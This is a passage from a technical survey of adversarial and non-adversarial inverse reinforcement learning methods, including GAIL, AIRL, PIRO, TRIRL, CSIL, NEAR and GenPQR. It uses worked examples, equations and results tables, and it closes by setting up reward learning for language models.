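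Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022) concluded that GAIL needs a locally smooth reward when it learns from stored experience. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* gives a more qualified answer, based on more than 500,000 trained agents, ten simulated control tasks and over 50 design choices. Explicit penalties on the discriminator mattered only for harder tasks, such as the humanoid. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer of the network to limit how quickly its output can change, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, often did as well as methods designed for adversarial training.

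The best learning rate for the discriminator was sometimes 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, and it depended strongly on the penalty used. Comparing penalties at a fixed discriminator learning rate can therefore give the wrong impression of which is best.

Reusing stored experience, as Discriminator-Actor-Critic does, greatly reduced the number of trials needed. Keeping every old trial worked best in most of the environments, despite the worry about outdated data. The larger study scored only imitation, so its results are consistent with the 2024 finding that AIRL rewards learned from stored experience transfer badly.

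Discriminator-Actor-Critic also introduced a fix for rewards that favour long or short episodes. When an episode ends early, the algorithm treats it as continuing in a special absorbing state, which the discriminator scores like any other state. If falling ends an episode and the expert never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the learner's data, so the discriminator gives it a low score. With $\log D$ as the reward, the learner then no longer gains by falling early to escape negative rewards. If the expert ends episodes by reaching a goal, the absorbing state also appears in the expert's data and receives a normal reward.

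Five of the ten tasks had episodes of variable length, and in all five, longer episodes went with better behaviour. GAIL's always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks without absorbing states, but the advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added. Some of GAIL's apparent success at imitation therefore came from a reward that favoured staying upright.

The study also found that demonstrations from trained agents are a poor substitute for human ones. AIRL's reward formula worked best with agent demonstrations, while GAIL's worked best with human ones. Nearly all the results in this section come from agent demonstrations, so they may not hold when people provide the demonstrations.

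*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* keeps the discriminator unchanged and searches for a better way to turn its output into a reward. The search starts from the four formulas compared earlier. A language model combines pairs of them into new formulas, written as code. Each new formula is scored by training a policy with it to convergence and measuring the distance between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations. The best formulas go on to the next generation.

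The search used a single game, a small version of Space Invaders, but the formula it found beat the human-designed ones overall on other games and on simulated robots. It also worked with a policy-training algorithm that the search hadn't used. The search dropped the mathematical conditions that link a formula to a measure of mismatch, so there is no convergence theory for the formula it found. The experiments used a gradient penalty, so they don't show that a better formula can replace one.

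### A better place to start

Much of the instability comes early in training, when learner and expert differ most. In the large study, starting from a policy trained by behaviour cloning helped very little in most environments. The cloned policy often deteriorated quickly, because the first updates came from a discriminator and a critic that still had random weights. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) addresses this by extracting both a starting reward and a starting policy from one round of behaviour cloning.

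Another option is to change where the learner begins each trial. In a corridor with 20 junctions, where one of the two turnings at each junction ends the attempt, a learner that chooses at random reaches the end about once in a million tries. If it starts at the last junction the expert passed, it succeeds half the time, and it can then start from progressively earlier junctions. This helps more in a joint loop, because the learner may have to search again whenever the reward changes.

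*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) resets the learner to states from the demonstrations. This is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a real robot. For example, nobody can place a legged robot in mid-stride at running speed. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) avoids resets by training the policy on a mixture of the expert's data and the learner's own trials. Both methods reduce wasted exploration, but they still train the policy against an adversarial reward.

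### Slower reward steps

ML-IRL, a non-adversarial method by Zeng and colleagues, fits the reward by maximum likelihood. In each round it improves the policy once, compares one expert trajectory with one of the learner's, and makes one small update to the reward.

Their proof limits how far the policy can fall behind the reward. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the policy's soft Q values after $k$ rounds, compared with the optimal values for the current reward. Zeng and colleagues show that

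$$e_k \;\le\; \gamma\, e_{k-1} + 2L\,\|\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of reward parameters and $L$ measures how strongly the optimal values respond to it. Each policy step removes part of the old error, and each reward step adds some new error. If no reward step is longer than $\delta$, the error settles at or below $2L\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20L\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. Halving the reward steps halves this limit.

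But very small steps make the reward slow to improve. For a run of $K$ rounds, Zeng and colleagues set the step size in proportion to $1/K^{\sigma}$, with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. At $\sigma = 1/2$, the average policy error and the average squared gradient of the likelihood both shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$. At that rate, making the gradient ten times smaller could take 10,000 times as many rounds.

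A zero gradient guarantees the best reward only when the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the analysis to neural rewards and proves that a similar loop finds the best reward and policy for certain very wide networks.

Zeng and colleagues also ran the disabled-ant transfer test. A new policy trained on their reward scored 188, compared with 320 for one trained on the true reward. They list AIRL at 130.3, the same figure Fu and colleagues reported in 2017.

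### A trust region for the reward

Even with a convergence theorem of this kind, individual updates can make the result worse. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) wanted reward updates that never lower the likelihood of the demonstrations. They modelled their approach on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a policy can change in one update so that its return under a fixed reward never falls.

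Up to a constant, the likelihood is a difference between two returns:

$$\ell(r) = J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi_r).$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the soft-optimal policy for $r$, and the learner's return includes the entropy bonus. Evaluating a new reward exactly would require training $\pi_r$ from scratch. Chen and colleagues instead use a surrogate that keeps the old policy:

$$\ell_{\text{old}}(r) = J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

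At the old reward, the surrogate has the same value and slope as the likelihood. Further away, it overestimates the likelihood because it ignores how the learner's policy would change. In the commuter example, suppose the queue penalty $w$ starts at 0.5. The learner then queues for 4.2 minutes a day and the commuter for 3.6, so raising $w$ lowers the frozen learner's reward more than the commuter's. The surrogate therefore keeps rising as $w$ grows, even up to 100, although the likelihood peaks at about 0.55.

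The framework, trust region reward optimisation (TRRO), therefore subtracts a penalty for moving. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\ell(r_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \ell_{\text{old}}(r_{\text{new}}) - C\varepsilon,$$

$$C = \frac{2|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{(5-\gamma)|A|R + (2 + \gamma - \gamma^2)|A|\log|A|}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

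where $R$ is the largest reward allowed. Each round solves for the optimal policy and then picks the reward that maximises the right-hand side of the inequality. At the old reward, that side equals the current likelihood, so its maximum can't be lower and the likelihood can't fall.

#### Does the reward ever move?

The penalty turns out to be so large that the update never changes the reward. When the reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the surrogate gains

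$$\sum_{s,a}\big(d_{\pi_E}(s,a) - d_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\big)\big(r_{\text{new}}(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

because each occupancy measure sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is $C\varepsilon$, and the first term of $C$ alone is larger than $2/(1-\gamma)$ whenever there are at least two actions. Any change to the reward therefore costs more than it can gain, and the best choice is to keep the old reward. The guarantee is true, but only because the likelihood stays the same.

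Chen and colleagues calculate that the constant $C$ is about 111,374 for CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The surrogate, however, can gain at most $20\varepsilon$. They acknowledge in a footnote that the update can get stuck at the old reward and suggest a wider search when it does. But the inequality above holds for every possible reward, so a wider search wouldn't help.

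The idea itself can be rescued with a penalty that depends on $\varepsilon^2$, which becomes negligible for small changes. The surrogate overstates the likelihood by the KL divergence between the old and new policies, added up over the states the old policy visits. A reward change of $\varepsilon$ shifts each soft Q value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) then gives

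$$\ell(r_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \ell_{\text{old}}(r_{\text{new}}) - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

For CartPole this penalty is $500\varepsilon^2$. If the surrogate gains 1 for each unit of $\varepsilon$, the best update has $\varepsilon = 0.001$, which is tiny but not zero. TRPO's penalty is also a KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small change, so TRPO doesn't get stuck this way.

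#### The practical algorithm

Chen and colleagues' practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient and so gives up the guarantee. It repeats these steps:

1. Improve the policy with $k$ rounds of soft actor-critic on the current reward.
2. Take $n$ gradient steps on the reward, raising the surrogate minus a coefficient times the distance between the new and old rewards on sampled data.
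3. Increase the coefficient if the reward moved much further than a target distance, or reduce it if the reward moved much less.

On CartPole, the average score was 314 with the adjustable coefficient and 19 with the theoretical $C$, roughly what random actions achieve.

In their main tests, Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with a dozen other methods on nine simulated tasks and averaged the results over five runs. Each task had one expert trajectory, except the pen task, which had ten.

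| Task | GAIL | ML-IRL | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,299 | 11,873 | 12,587 | 12,266 |
| Walker | 4,158 | 4,795 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Ant | 997 | 5,383 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 508 | 5,573 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
| Ant in a small maze | 5.2 | 4.2 | 25.7 | 35.6 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 1.3 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 26.9 |
| Ant in a large maze | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
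| Robot hand turning a pen | −9 | −251 | 254 | 1,063 |

PIRO scored higher than every other learner on eight of the nine tasks, and GAIL beat it on the hopper. On the first five tasks, PIRO beat ML-IRL, the most similar method, by 1 to 18 per cent. Its lead was much larger in the mazes, though it still scored far below the expert in the medium maze.

Many of the other methods scored suspiciously low in Chen and colleagues' tests. On the humanoid, GAIL scored 508 and f-IRL, which matches the expert's state visits, scored 470, compared with 3,016 and 5,244 in Zeng and colleagues' tests, which also used a single trajectory. Swamy and colleagues' reset method scored 0.3 on the half-cheetah. The results are decent evidence that PIRO imitates well, but only weak evidence that adversarial methods can't, because Chen and colleagues gave every method the same batch size and number of training steps.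 That is fair, but it may leave some methods badly tuned.

It is also unclear whether the trust region contributed anything. At the start of each update the new and old rewards are identical, so the distance between them is zero and the penalty gives the first gradient step no useful direction. The penalty can affect only later steps, but the settings listed for all nine tasks have $n = 1$, a single reward step per update. If the experiments ran as listed, PIRO's reward update was the same plain gradient step as ML-IRL's, and PIRO's advantage had another source. This would also fit the finding that changing the penalty's settings made little difference to the scores.

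### Fitting the reward to the policy

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit the policy's step and then adjust the reward to match the new policy. Their algorithm, TRIRL, starts from a reward $r_{\text{old}}$ and its soft-optimal policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and proposes a new reward $\tilde r$. It improves the policy on $\tilde r$ but keeps it close to $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The new policy therefore isn't optimal for $\tilde r$, but it is exactly optimal for a reward between $r_{\text{old}}$ and $\tilde r$.

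To see why, write the limit on the policy as a penalty with multiplier $\kappa$. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] + H(\pi) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r + \kappa \log \pi_{\text{old}}] + (1+\kappa)H(\pi),$$

with the KL divergence added up over the states that $\pi$ visits. Dividing by $1+\kappa$ gives an ordinary soft-optimal problem with the reward $(\tilde r + \kappa \log \pi_{\text{old}})/(1+\kappa)$. Since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is soft-optimal for $r_{\text{old}}$, its log-probabilities equal $r_{\text{old}}$ plus potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour. The new policy is therefore soft-optimal for

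$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + \frac{\tilde r - r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}.$$

TRIRL keeps this smaller reward step. It never has to solve the whole planning problem, but in theory each policy is still optimal for the reward stored with it.

TRIRL proposes a new reward by moving the current one a fraction of the way towards $\beta$ times a discriminator's log-odds. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on matching the expert and less on entropy. In the commuter example, suppose the reward starts at zero, so the learner takes each road half the time. With $\beta = 10$ and a fraction of 0.5, the proposed reward favours the back road by $0.5 \times 10 \times \log 4 \approx 6.9$. A learner that fully optimised this reward would take the back road 99.9 per cent of the time.

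If the trust region stops the learner at 70 per cent, $1 + \kappa$ is about 8.2, and the corrected reward is only 0.85 higher for the back road. A soft-optimal driver with that reward difference takes the back road exactly 70 per cent of the time. Further rounds bring the learner to 78 per cent, and the entropy term keeps it just short of the commuter's 80. The reward difference settles at 1.26, whereas in GAIL it falls to zero.

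In theory, each round brings the learner closer to the expert in KL divergence. In practice, the discriminator only estimates the log-odds, and the strictest version limits the policy separately in every state, which departs slightly from the theorem. Diwan and colleagues say that TRIRL always benefits from a more accurate discriminator, which is true if "more accurate" means that it estimates the odds better. But if the learner's and expert's data don't overlap at all, the true log-odds are infinite, and training can't produce a sensible estimate.

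TRIRL matched or beat the other methods on most of eight simulated tasks, including a humanoid robot learning from motion capture, with 20 runs per method. It performed poorly without the reward correction, and so did GAIL when given the same limit on policy changes. This suggests the improvement comes from the correction itself. There is no comparable evidence for PIRO's trust region.

Diwan and colleagues also trained a new policy from scratch on the frozen final reward, the test that GAIL's rewards had failed. They used a version of TRIRL whose reward is a weighted sum of learned features. The table shows normalised scores.

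| Task | TRIRL, original policy | TRIRL, new policy | AIRL, original policy | AIRL, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

AIRL imitated better on the hopper, but its final reward was nearly useless for training a new policy there. TRIRL's rewards remained mostly effective for training new policies on all four tasks, although the drop in performance on the ant shows that they were not fully optimal.

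TRIRL's rewards also transferred better than AIRL's when the dynamics changed. On the ant with disabled legs, a new policy scored 0.89 with TRIRL's reward and 0.42 with AIRL's. With the half-cheetah running into a constant wind, the scores were 0.63 and 0.16, and under Martian gravity they were 0.30 and −0.10. The comparison may understate AIRL because Diwan and colleagues trained the new policies with PPO. In the 2024 tests, AIRL's rewards came close to the true reward when researchers used soft actor-critic instead. TRIRL also can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so a reward that passes the retraining test can still mislead an agent in a new environment.

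## Avoiding the joint loop: one function for both, or the reward first

Trust regions and smaller reward steps limit how far the reward moves in each round, but the policy still trains on a reward that keeps changing. Some methods instead learn a single soft Q function that determines both a policy and a reward, so they have no separate reward to update. Others learn the reward from the demonstrations before policy training begins, then keep it fixed.

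### One Q function for both

With $\sigma = 1$, the soft-optimal policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\{Q(s,a) - V(s)\}$, where $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. A Q function therefore gives us a policy directly. It also gives us a reward, if we rearrange the soft Bellman equation:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

*IQ-Learn* (2021) proves that, for a fixed policy, rewards and soft Q functions correspond one-to-one. An algorithm can therefore search over Q functions instead of rewards, without having to solve a planning problem inside the search.

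The usual target is the likelihood of the demonstrations. Since $\log \pi = Q - V$, and $Q$ is $r_Q$ plus the discounted value of the next state, all the values after the first cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_Q(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

According to *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, IQ-Learn and the earlier method SQIL both maximise this quantity with a regulariser added. The regulariser matters a great deal because the left-hand side is just the behaviour cloning objective with less weight on later actions.

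*SQIL* (2019) uses a fixed reward instead of learning one. The learner gets 1 for every demonstrated step and 0 for every step it takes itself, and runs ordinary soft Q-learning on both. The paper interprets this as behaviour cloning with a preference for implied rewards that are mostly zero. Where the implied reward is zero, an action's value comes only from what it leads to, so a learner that has drifted off the expert's path prefers actions that lead back to it. SQIL was competitive with GAIL on tasks including Atari games and simulated robots.

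SQIL's labels are fixed, but the average label of a state-action pair changes during training. If half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the learner, this average is $d_{\pi_E}/(d_{\pi_E} + d_\pi)$, which is also the output of GAIL's ideal discriminator. SQIL avoids the errors of a badly trained discriminator, but its effective reward still depends on the learner's policy.

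#### Why the implied reward may not transfer

A Q function mixes what the expert wants with where actions lead. Suppose the expert in the left-right problem goes left only because they like being at L. If the destinations swap, an agent that keeps using the old Q function still goes left and ends up at R.

Extracting $r_Q$ and planning again should fix this, but only if the learned values are right. Adding a constant to every Q value in a state changes the implied reward only by potential shaping, which can't be detected from the demonstrations, so the regulariser determines the reward, not the expert's behaviour. At R, for example, only one action is available, so we can't infer the state's value from the demonstrations. If the network gives R a value of −5 instead of 0, the implied reward for going right is $0 - 0.9 \times (-5) = 4.5$, the same shaped reward that sent the agent the wrong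 way after the swap.

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, tested how well trained policies perform under new dynamics. In a small problem with one starting state, one goal and one forbidden state, IQ-Learn, GAIL and behaviour cloning all matched the expert's score of 1.237. When a random wind disturbed every state, the expert scored 0.052 and GAIL 0.043, but IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning scored only 0.002. In another problem, where the expert started from all over the state space, IQ-Learn and GAIL scored almost the same in the wind. These results show that IQ-Learn's policy can be brittle where demonstrations are missing, but they don't test its reward, because nobody retrained the policies.

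Joint training is also harder to avoid fully for robots. A computer can calculate $V$ exactly when there are only a few discrete actions, but with continuous actions it usually needs a second network to represent the policy, and the two networks then train together. Watson and colleagues found that IQ-Learn struggled on tasks with a 27-dimensional robot hand. When they started it from a cloned policy, it quickly unlearned the cloned behaviour because its initial rewards were random.

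### A reward made from the clone

Watson and colleagues' own method, coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), starts with behaviour cloning and turns the clone into a reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloned policy, $p$ is uniform and $\alpha$ is a temperature. This is the trivial estimator plus a constant. For the commuter, with $\alpha = 1$, it gives 0.47 to the back road and −0.92 to the motorway. The clone is already soft-optimal for this reward, which is what "coherent" refers to, so reinforcement learning has no reason to begin by unlearning it.

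Training a policy on a reward that it already maximises helps in states that the demonstrations don't cover. There the clone should give every action equal probability, which makes the reward zero for every action. In familiar states the expert's actions earn positive rewards, so a learner that leaves these states has an incentive to return, which cloning alone doesn't provide.

Far from their data, ordinary neural networks tend to predict extreme actions with unjustified confidence instead of falling back to a uniform distribution, which would produce large rewards in unfamiliar states. Watson and colleagues therefore gave the policy a wide final layer with a periodic activation function, which makes the policy approximately uniform away from the data. They also penalised the policy for moving away from the clone, because policies diverged without this penalty.

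CSIL came close to the best competing method on standard walking and running tasks, and it matched or beat behaviour cloning on the robot-hand tasks. It could solve some complex tasks from a single demonstration, even though the cloned policy was ineffective. But when a policy cloned from plenty of demonstrations failed, as it did at fitting a nut onto a peg using camera images, CSIL failed too.

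In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied an improved version to pi-0.5, a large robot-control model. They froze pi-0.5 and trained a much smaller policy alongside it, and the robot executed the average of the two policies' actions. They had also tried having the small policy learn only a correction to pi-0.5, but that gave a poor reward because a clone of the corrections mostly models pi-0.5's errors and so is bad at telling expert actions from others.

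The combined policy succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on five of six simulated manipulation tasks and did no worse than pi-0.5 alone on the sixth. On a real robot, fine-tuning took less than 30 minutes of practice. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1 per step until success did worse in the simulations. The simulator supplemented the learned reward by signalling when the learner had completed the task.

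### NEAR: scoring closeness to recorded motion

Motion-capture recordings contain poses but not the muscle forces behind them, so there are no actions to clone. NEAR, the method that Diwan and colleagues compared with AMP, learns a reward from the poses alone. It takes a pair of consecutive poses $x$ from the recordings, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to get $x'$, and trains a network $e$ whose slope points back towards the original:

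$$\nabla e(x',\sigma) \approx \frac{x - x'}{\sigma^2}.$$

Many originals could have produced the same noisy pair, so the network learns the average direction back to them, which is the slope of the log-density of the blurred data. The energy function $e$ is therefore high for movements like the expert's and falls smoothly with distance from them.

For the expert driver who always keeps to the centre of the lane, $e$ is $-x^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. With $\sigma = 1$, a car in the ditch three metres to the right scores 4.5 less than a car in the centre. The discriminator in the same example scored the ditch higher than the centre.

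The choice of noise level $\sigma$ is a trade-off. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the network is trained on almost no examples more than half a metre from the centre, so its output in the ditch is unreliable. With $\sigma = 20$, the reward is sensible over a wide area but barely distinguishes good driving from slightly worse driving. NEAR uses 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01, each about 14 per cent smaller than the last. Policy training starts at the highest level. It moves to the next lower level when the average return rises by a set percentage, and moves back up if the return falls by the same percentage.

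NEAR's reward is therefore not strictly constant. In practice all the levels share one network, and the method divides its output by $\sigma$, so each move to a finer level stretches the differences between scores by about 17 per cent. The method also subtracts the learner's recent average return from the reward and squashes the result into a fixed range, so the same movement gets a lower reward as the learner improves. But the network itself stays fixed, and these adjustments can't reverse its ranking of movements the way retraining a discriminator can.

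In the earlier comparison of poses, AMP did better on the left punch, crane pose, mummy walk and spin kick. NEAR came closer to the expert's speed when walking (1.25 metres per second, compared with 1.31 for the expert and 1.87 for AMP) and running (3.52, compared with 3.55 for the expert and 3.79 for AMP).

Diwan and colleagues also combined each learned reward with a hand-written one for reaching a target. NEAR had a higher task return than AMP when the character walked (2.75 versus 2.23) or ran (1.74 versus −0.15). AMP's return was slightly higher when the character also had to punch the target (3.85 versus 3.60).

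AMP outperformed NEAR most in pose accuracy on the three tasks with the fewest recordings. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the whole distribution of expert movements, which is hard with so little data, whereas AMP's discriminator only has to distinguish between two sets of movements. The pose errors were measured on only the 20 highest-scoring runs out of several thousand, so typical runs may be worse for both methods.

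### Recovering the reward by regression

An economist or a safety auditor may want the reward itself, and a shaped reward like CSIL's isn't enough if the dynamics might change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a method called GenPQR that makes the choice among compatible rewards explicit. The analyst picks a reference distribution over actions, $\mu(a \mid s)$, and states what the average reward under it should be in each state, $g(s)$. Fixing the reward of one anchor action is a special case. GenPQR then takes three steps:

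1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, which gives an estimate of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Use repeated regressions to solve $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')$.
3. Compute the reward $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a') + g(s)$.

Averaging step 3 over $\mu$ gives exactly $g(s)$, as the analyst required. Substituting step 2 into step 3 gives $\log \pi$ plus potential shaping, so the reward also fits the expert's behaviour. The regressions evaluate a fixed policy, $\mu$, so no policy is updated while the reward is being learned.

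In the left-right problem, the expert goes left 73 per cent of the time, so the log-probabilities of going left and right are −0.31 and −1.31. If the analyst correctly sets the reward for going right, and for the last step, to zero, the method returns a reward of 1 for going left. GenPQR works out what the analyst's assumption implies but can't check it, so a wrong value for leaving R would lead to a wrong answer, as it did for the analyst in the earlier example.

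Small errors in the classifier's probabilities matter most for rare actions. If the expert takes an action 1 per cent of the time and the classifier estimates 0.5 per cent, the log-probability is off by 0.69. The same half-percentage-point error on an action taken 50 per cent of the time changes the log-probability by only 0.01.

The main experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns from the steps where the expert took the anchor action. With 1,000 trajectories and a rarely used anchor, the mean squared error was 0.76 for GenPQR and 1.48 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. These were simulations in which the anchor's reward really was zero. In the first two comparisons, both methods took their policy estimate from AIRL, so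 they still relied on an adversarial loop, although GenPQR also works with behaviour cloning.

A second source of data can replace the guess about an anchor. In medicine, hospital records might show how patients fared on average under standard care, which gives $g(s)$ directly. In a simulation with 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories of such outcome data cut GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21.

#### Loop-free inverse reinforcement learning

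Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, start from a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. To do this, it has to learn how the expert's log-probability changes as the action changes. In a soft-optimal policy $\log \pi = Q - V$, and $V$ doesn't depend on the action, so

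$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The method, LFIRL, trains a Q network to match these slopes and to score each expert action above slightly altered versions of it. It then fits $V$ by regression. Adding a constant to every Q value in a state doesn't change the slopes, so the next stage chooses that constant by favouring small implied rewards and setting the value of absorbing states to zero. The last stage trains a reward network on $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. Each stage runs once, using stored data from the expert and from a non-expert reference policy.

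The table shows average running times in hours, including the time to train the diffusion policy.

| Task | LFIRL | Fastest other method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 3.2 times |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 2.5 times |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 1.7 times |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 1.87 | 3.33 | 1.8 times |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.62 | 1.57 | 2.5 times |
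| Robot hand turning a pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 2.2 times |

LFIRL produces only a reward, so anyone who wants a policy must still train one, whereas a method like AIRL produces both. Chen and colleagues trained new policies on LFIRL's frozen reward for the mazes and the kitchen tasks, and these policies did best or nearly best in most cases. This is good evidence that a reward learned without a loop can be usable. Performance dropped when they gave LFIRL only half or a quarter of the demonstrations.

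Chen and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones on the same state-action pairs. The average correlation was 0.77 for LFIRL, 0.69 for ML-IRL, 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Demonstrations can't distinguish a reward from a version of it changed by potential shaping, so LFIRL's correlation is high partly because its bias toward small rewards suited these tasks. They tested the new policies in the original environments, where shaping does no harm.

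### What a fixed reward can't correct

Joint training corrects the reward when the learner finds a bad behaviour that scores highly. A frozen reward doesn't change, so any behaviour it overrates at the start of training is still overrated at the end.

A stronger optimiser makes this worse. Suppose a learned reward scores many equally good behaviours, each with an independent random error of standard deviation 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 behaviours is overrated by about 1.5, the highest of 1,000 by about 3.2, and the highest of a million by about 4.9. Searching more behaviours therefore raises the score without improving the behaviour. Real errors are not independent, and they can be much larger where there is no data.

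CSIL's penalty for departing from the cloned policy reduces this risk, and so does averaging the learner's actions with pi-0.5's, but both limit how far the learner can improve on its starting point. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can exploit spurious values in their reward, so they sometimes use the learner's own data to update the reward during training and remove those values. This brings back some of the joint loop, though training starts from a much better reward.

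Rewards based on density have another problem, which more data doesn't solve. Suppose an expert driver spends 50 per cent of each journey waiting at traffic lights, 30 per cent cruising and 20 per cent turning. If the reward is the logarithm of these frequencies, each step of waiting earns −0.69, cruising −1.20 and turning −1.61. The expert averages −1.03 per step, so a learner that only waits at traffic lights scores higher than the expert.

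AIRL's log-odds avoid this by subtracting the logarithm of the learner's own frequencies. If the learner waits 98 per cent of the time and cruises 1 per cent, waiting has a reward of −0.67 and cruising 3.40, so the learner starts moving again. The subtracted term makes the adversarial reward unstable, but it also makes the learner reproduce all of the expert's behaviour instead of just the most common part.

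Diwan and colleagues describe NEAR's reward as a measure of closeness to the expert's motion. With both NEAR and AMP, they found that policies tend to get stuck when the recordings contain the same movement in both directions. A character that rocks back and forth between two poses would look like the expert at every step without making progress. The researchers had to specify the goal of walking separately, by adding a simple reward for moving forwards and staying upright. This reduced the average difference between the walking character's poses and the expert's from 0.49 to 0.42 metres.

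### Rewards that people can inspect and edit

If a reward stays fixed, people can at least examine it before a policy uses it. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning rewards as separate objects that people can inspect, correct and reuse with different agents. The reward model would learn from expert data, plus examples of bad behaviour where available, without involving a policy. Automated attackers would then search for situations it scores wrongly, and human experts would review the most important ones.

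They suggest that an engineer could repair the model by changing the function that converts its raw score into a reward, adding corrective examples, or editing the network's weights. Each repair would have to be tested to make sure it hadn't damaged anything else, which is a real risk with deep networks because a local correction can change scores elsewhere. Simpler models that compare each state with stored examples are easier to edit, but they work poorly with complex inputs such as images.

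The proposal is a research agenda without experiments. Its only demonstration is an illustrated toy world, where a reward model wrongly gives one region a high score and a patch removes the error. It is still unknown whether auditors could find such regions in a large model before a strong optimiser does. The automated attackers would do much the same job as the learner in adversarial training, since they look for behaviour that scores well but shouldn't, but a person would approve each correction and the reward would stay fixed between versions.

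Malomgré and Simoens suggest adding these rewards to a task reward as potential shaping, so that updates to the reward model don't change which behaviour is optimal in the long run. But this also prevents the reward model from making an unsafe optimal policy safer. For such cases they would use the reward model as a penalty instead, and a policy could then exploit any errors in the model.

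## Learning rewards from demonstrations for language models

A person who writes a good answer to a question has demonstrated how to answer it, and language models have a huge supply of such demonstrations. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the tokens of the response, which are words or pieces of words. The state is everything written so far and the action is the next token:

$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \dots, y_t).$$

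The policy is the language model itself, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

### What text makes easier

When a language model generates text, the next state is always the old state with one token added, so the dynamics don't have to be estimated. The model can also resume from any half-finished response, whereas a robot can't be put back in mid-stride. Because the transitions aren't random, the two kinds of entropy that differed in the drawbridge example are the same here. This changes if the model talks to users or runs software, because users' replies and the software's output also become part of the state.

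Potential shaping is also less of a danger, since appending a token works the same way on every task. Shaping can add a point for one token and subtract it at the next, but it changes the total reward of every complete response to a prompt by the same constant. At best, we can therefore infer from demonstrations how much better one response is than another, but not which of its tokens made it better.

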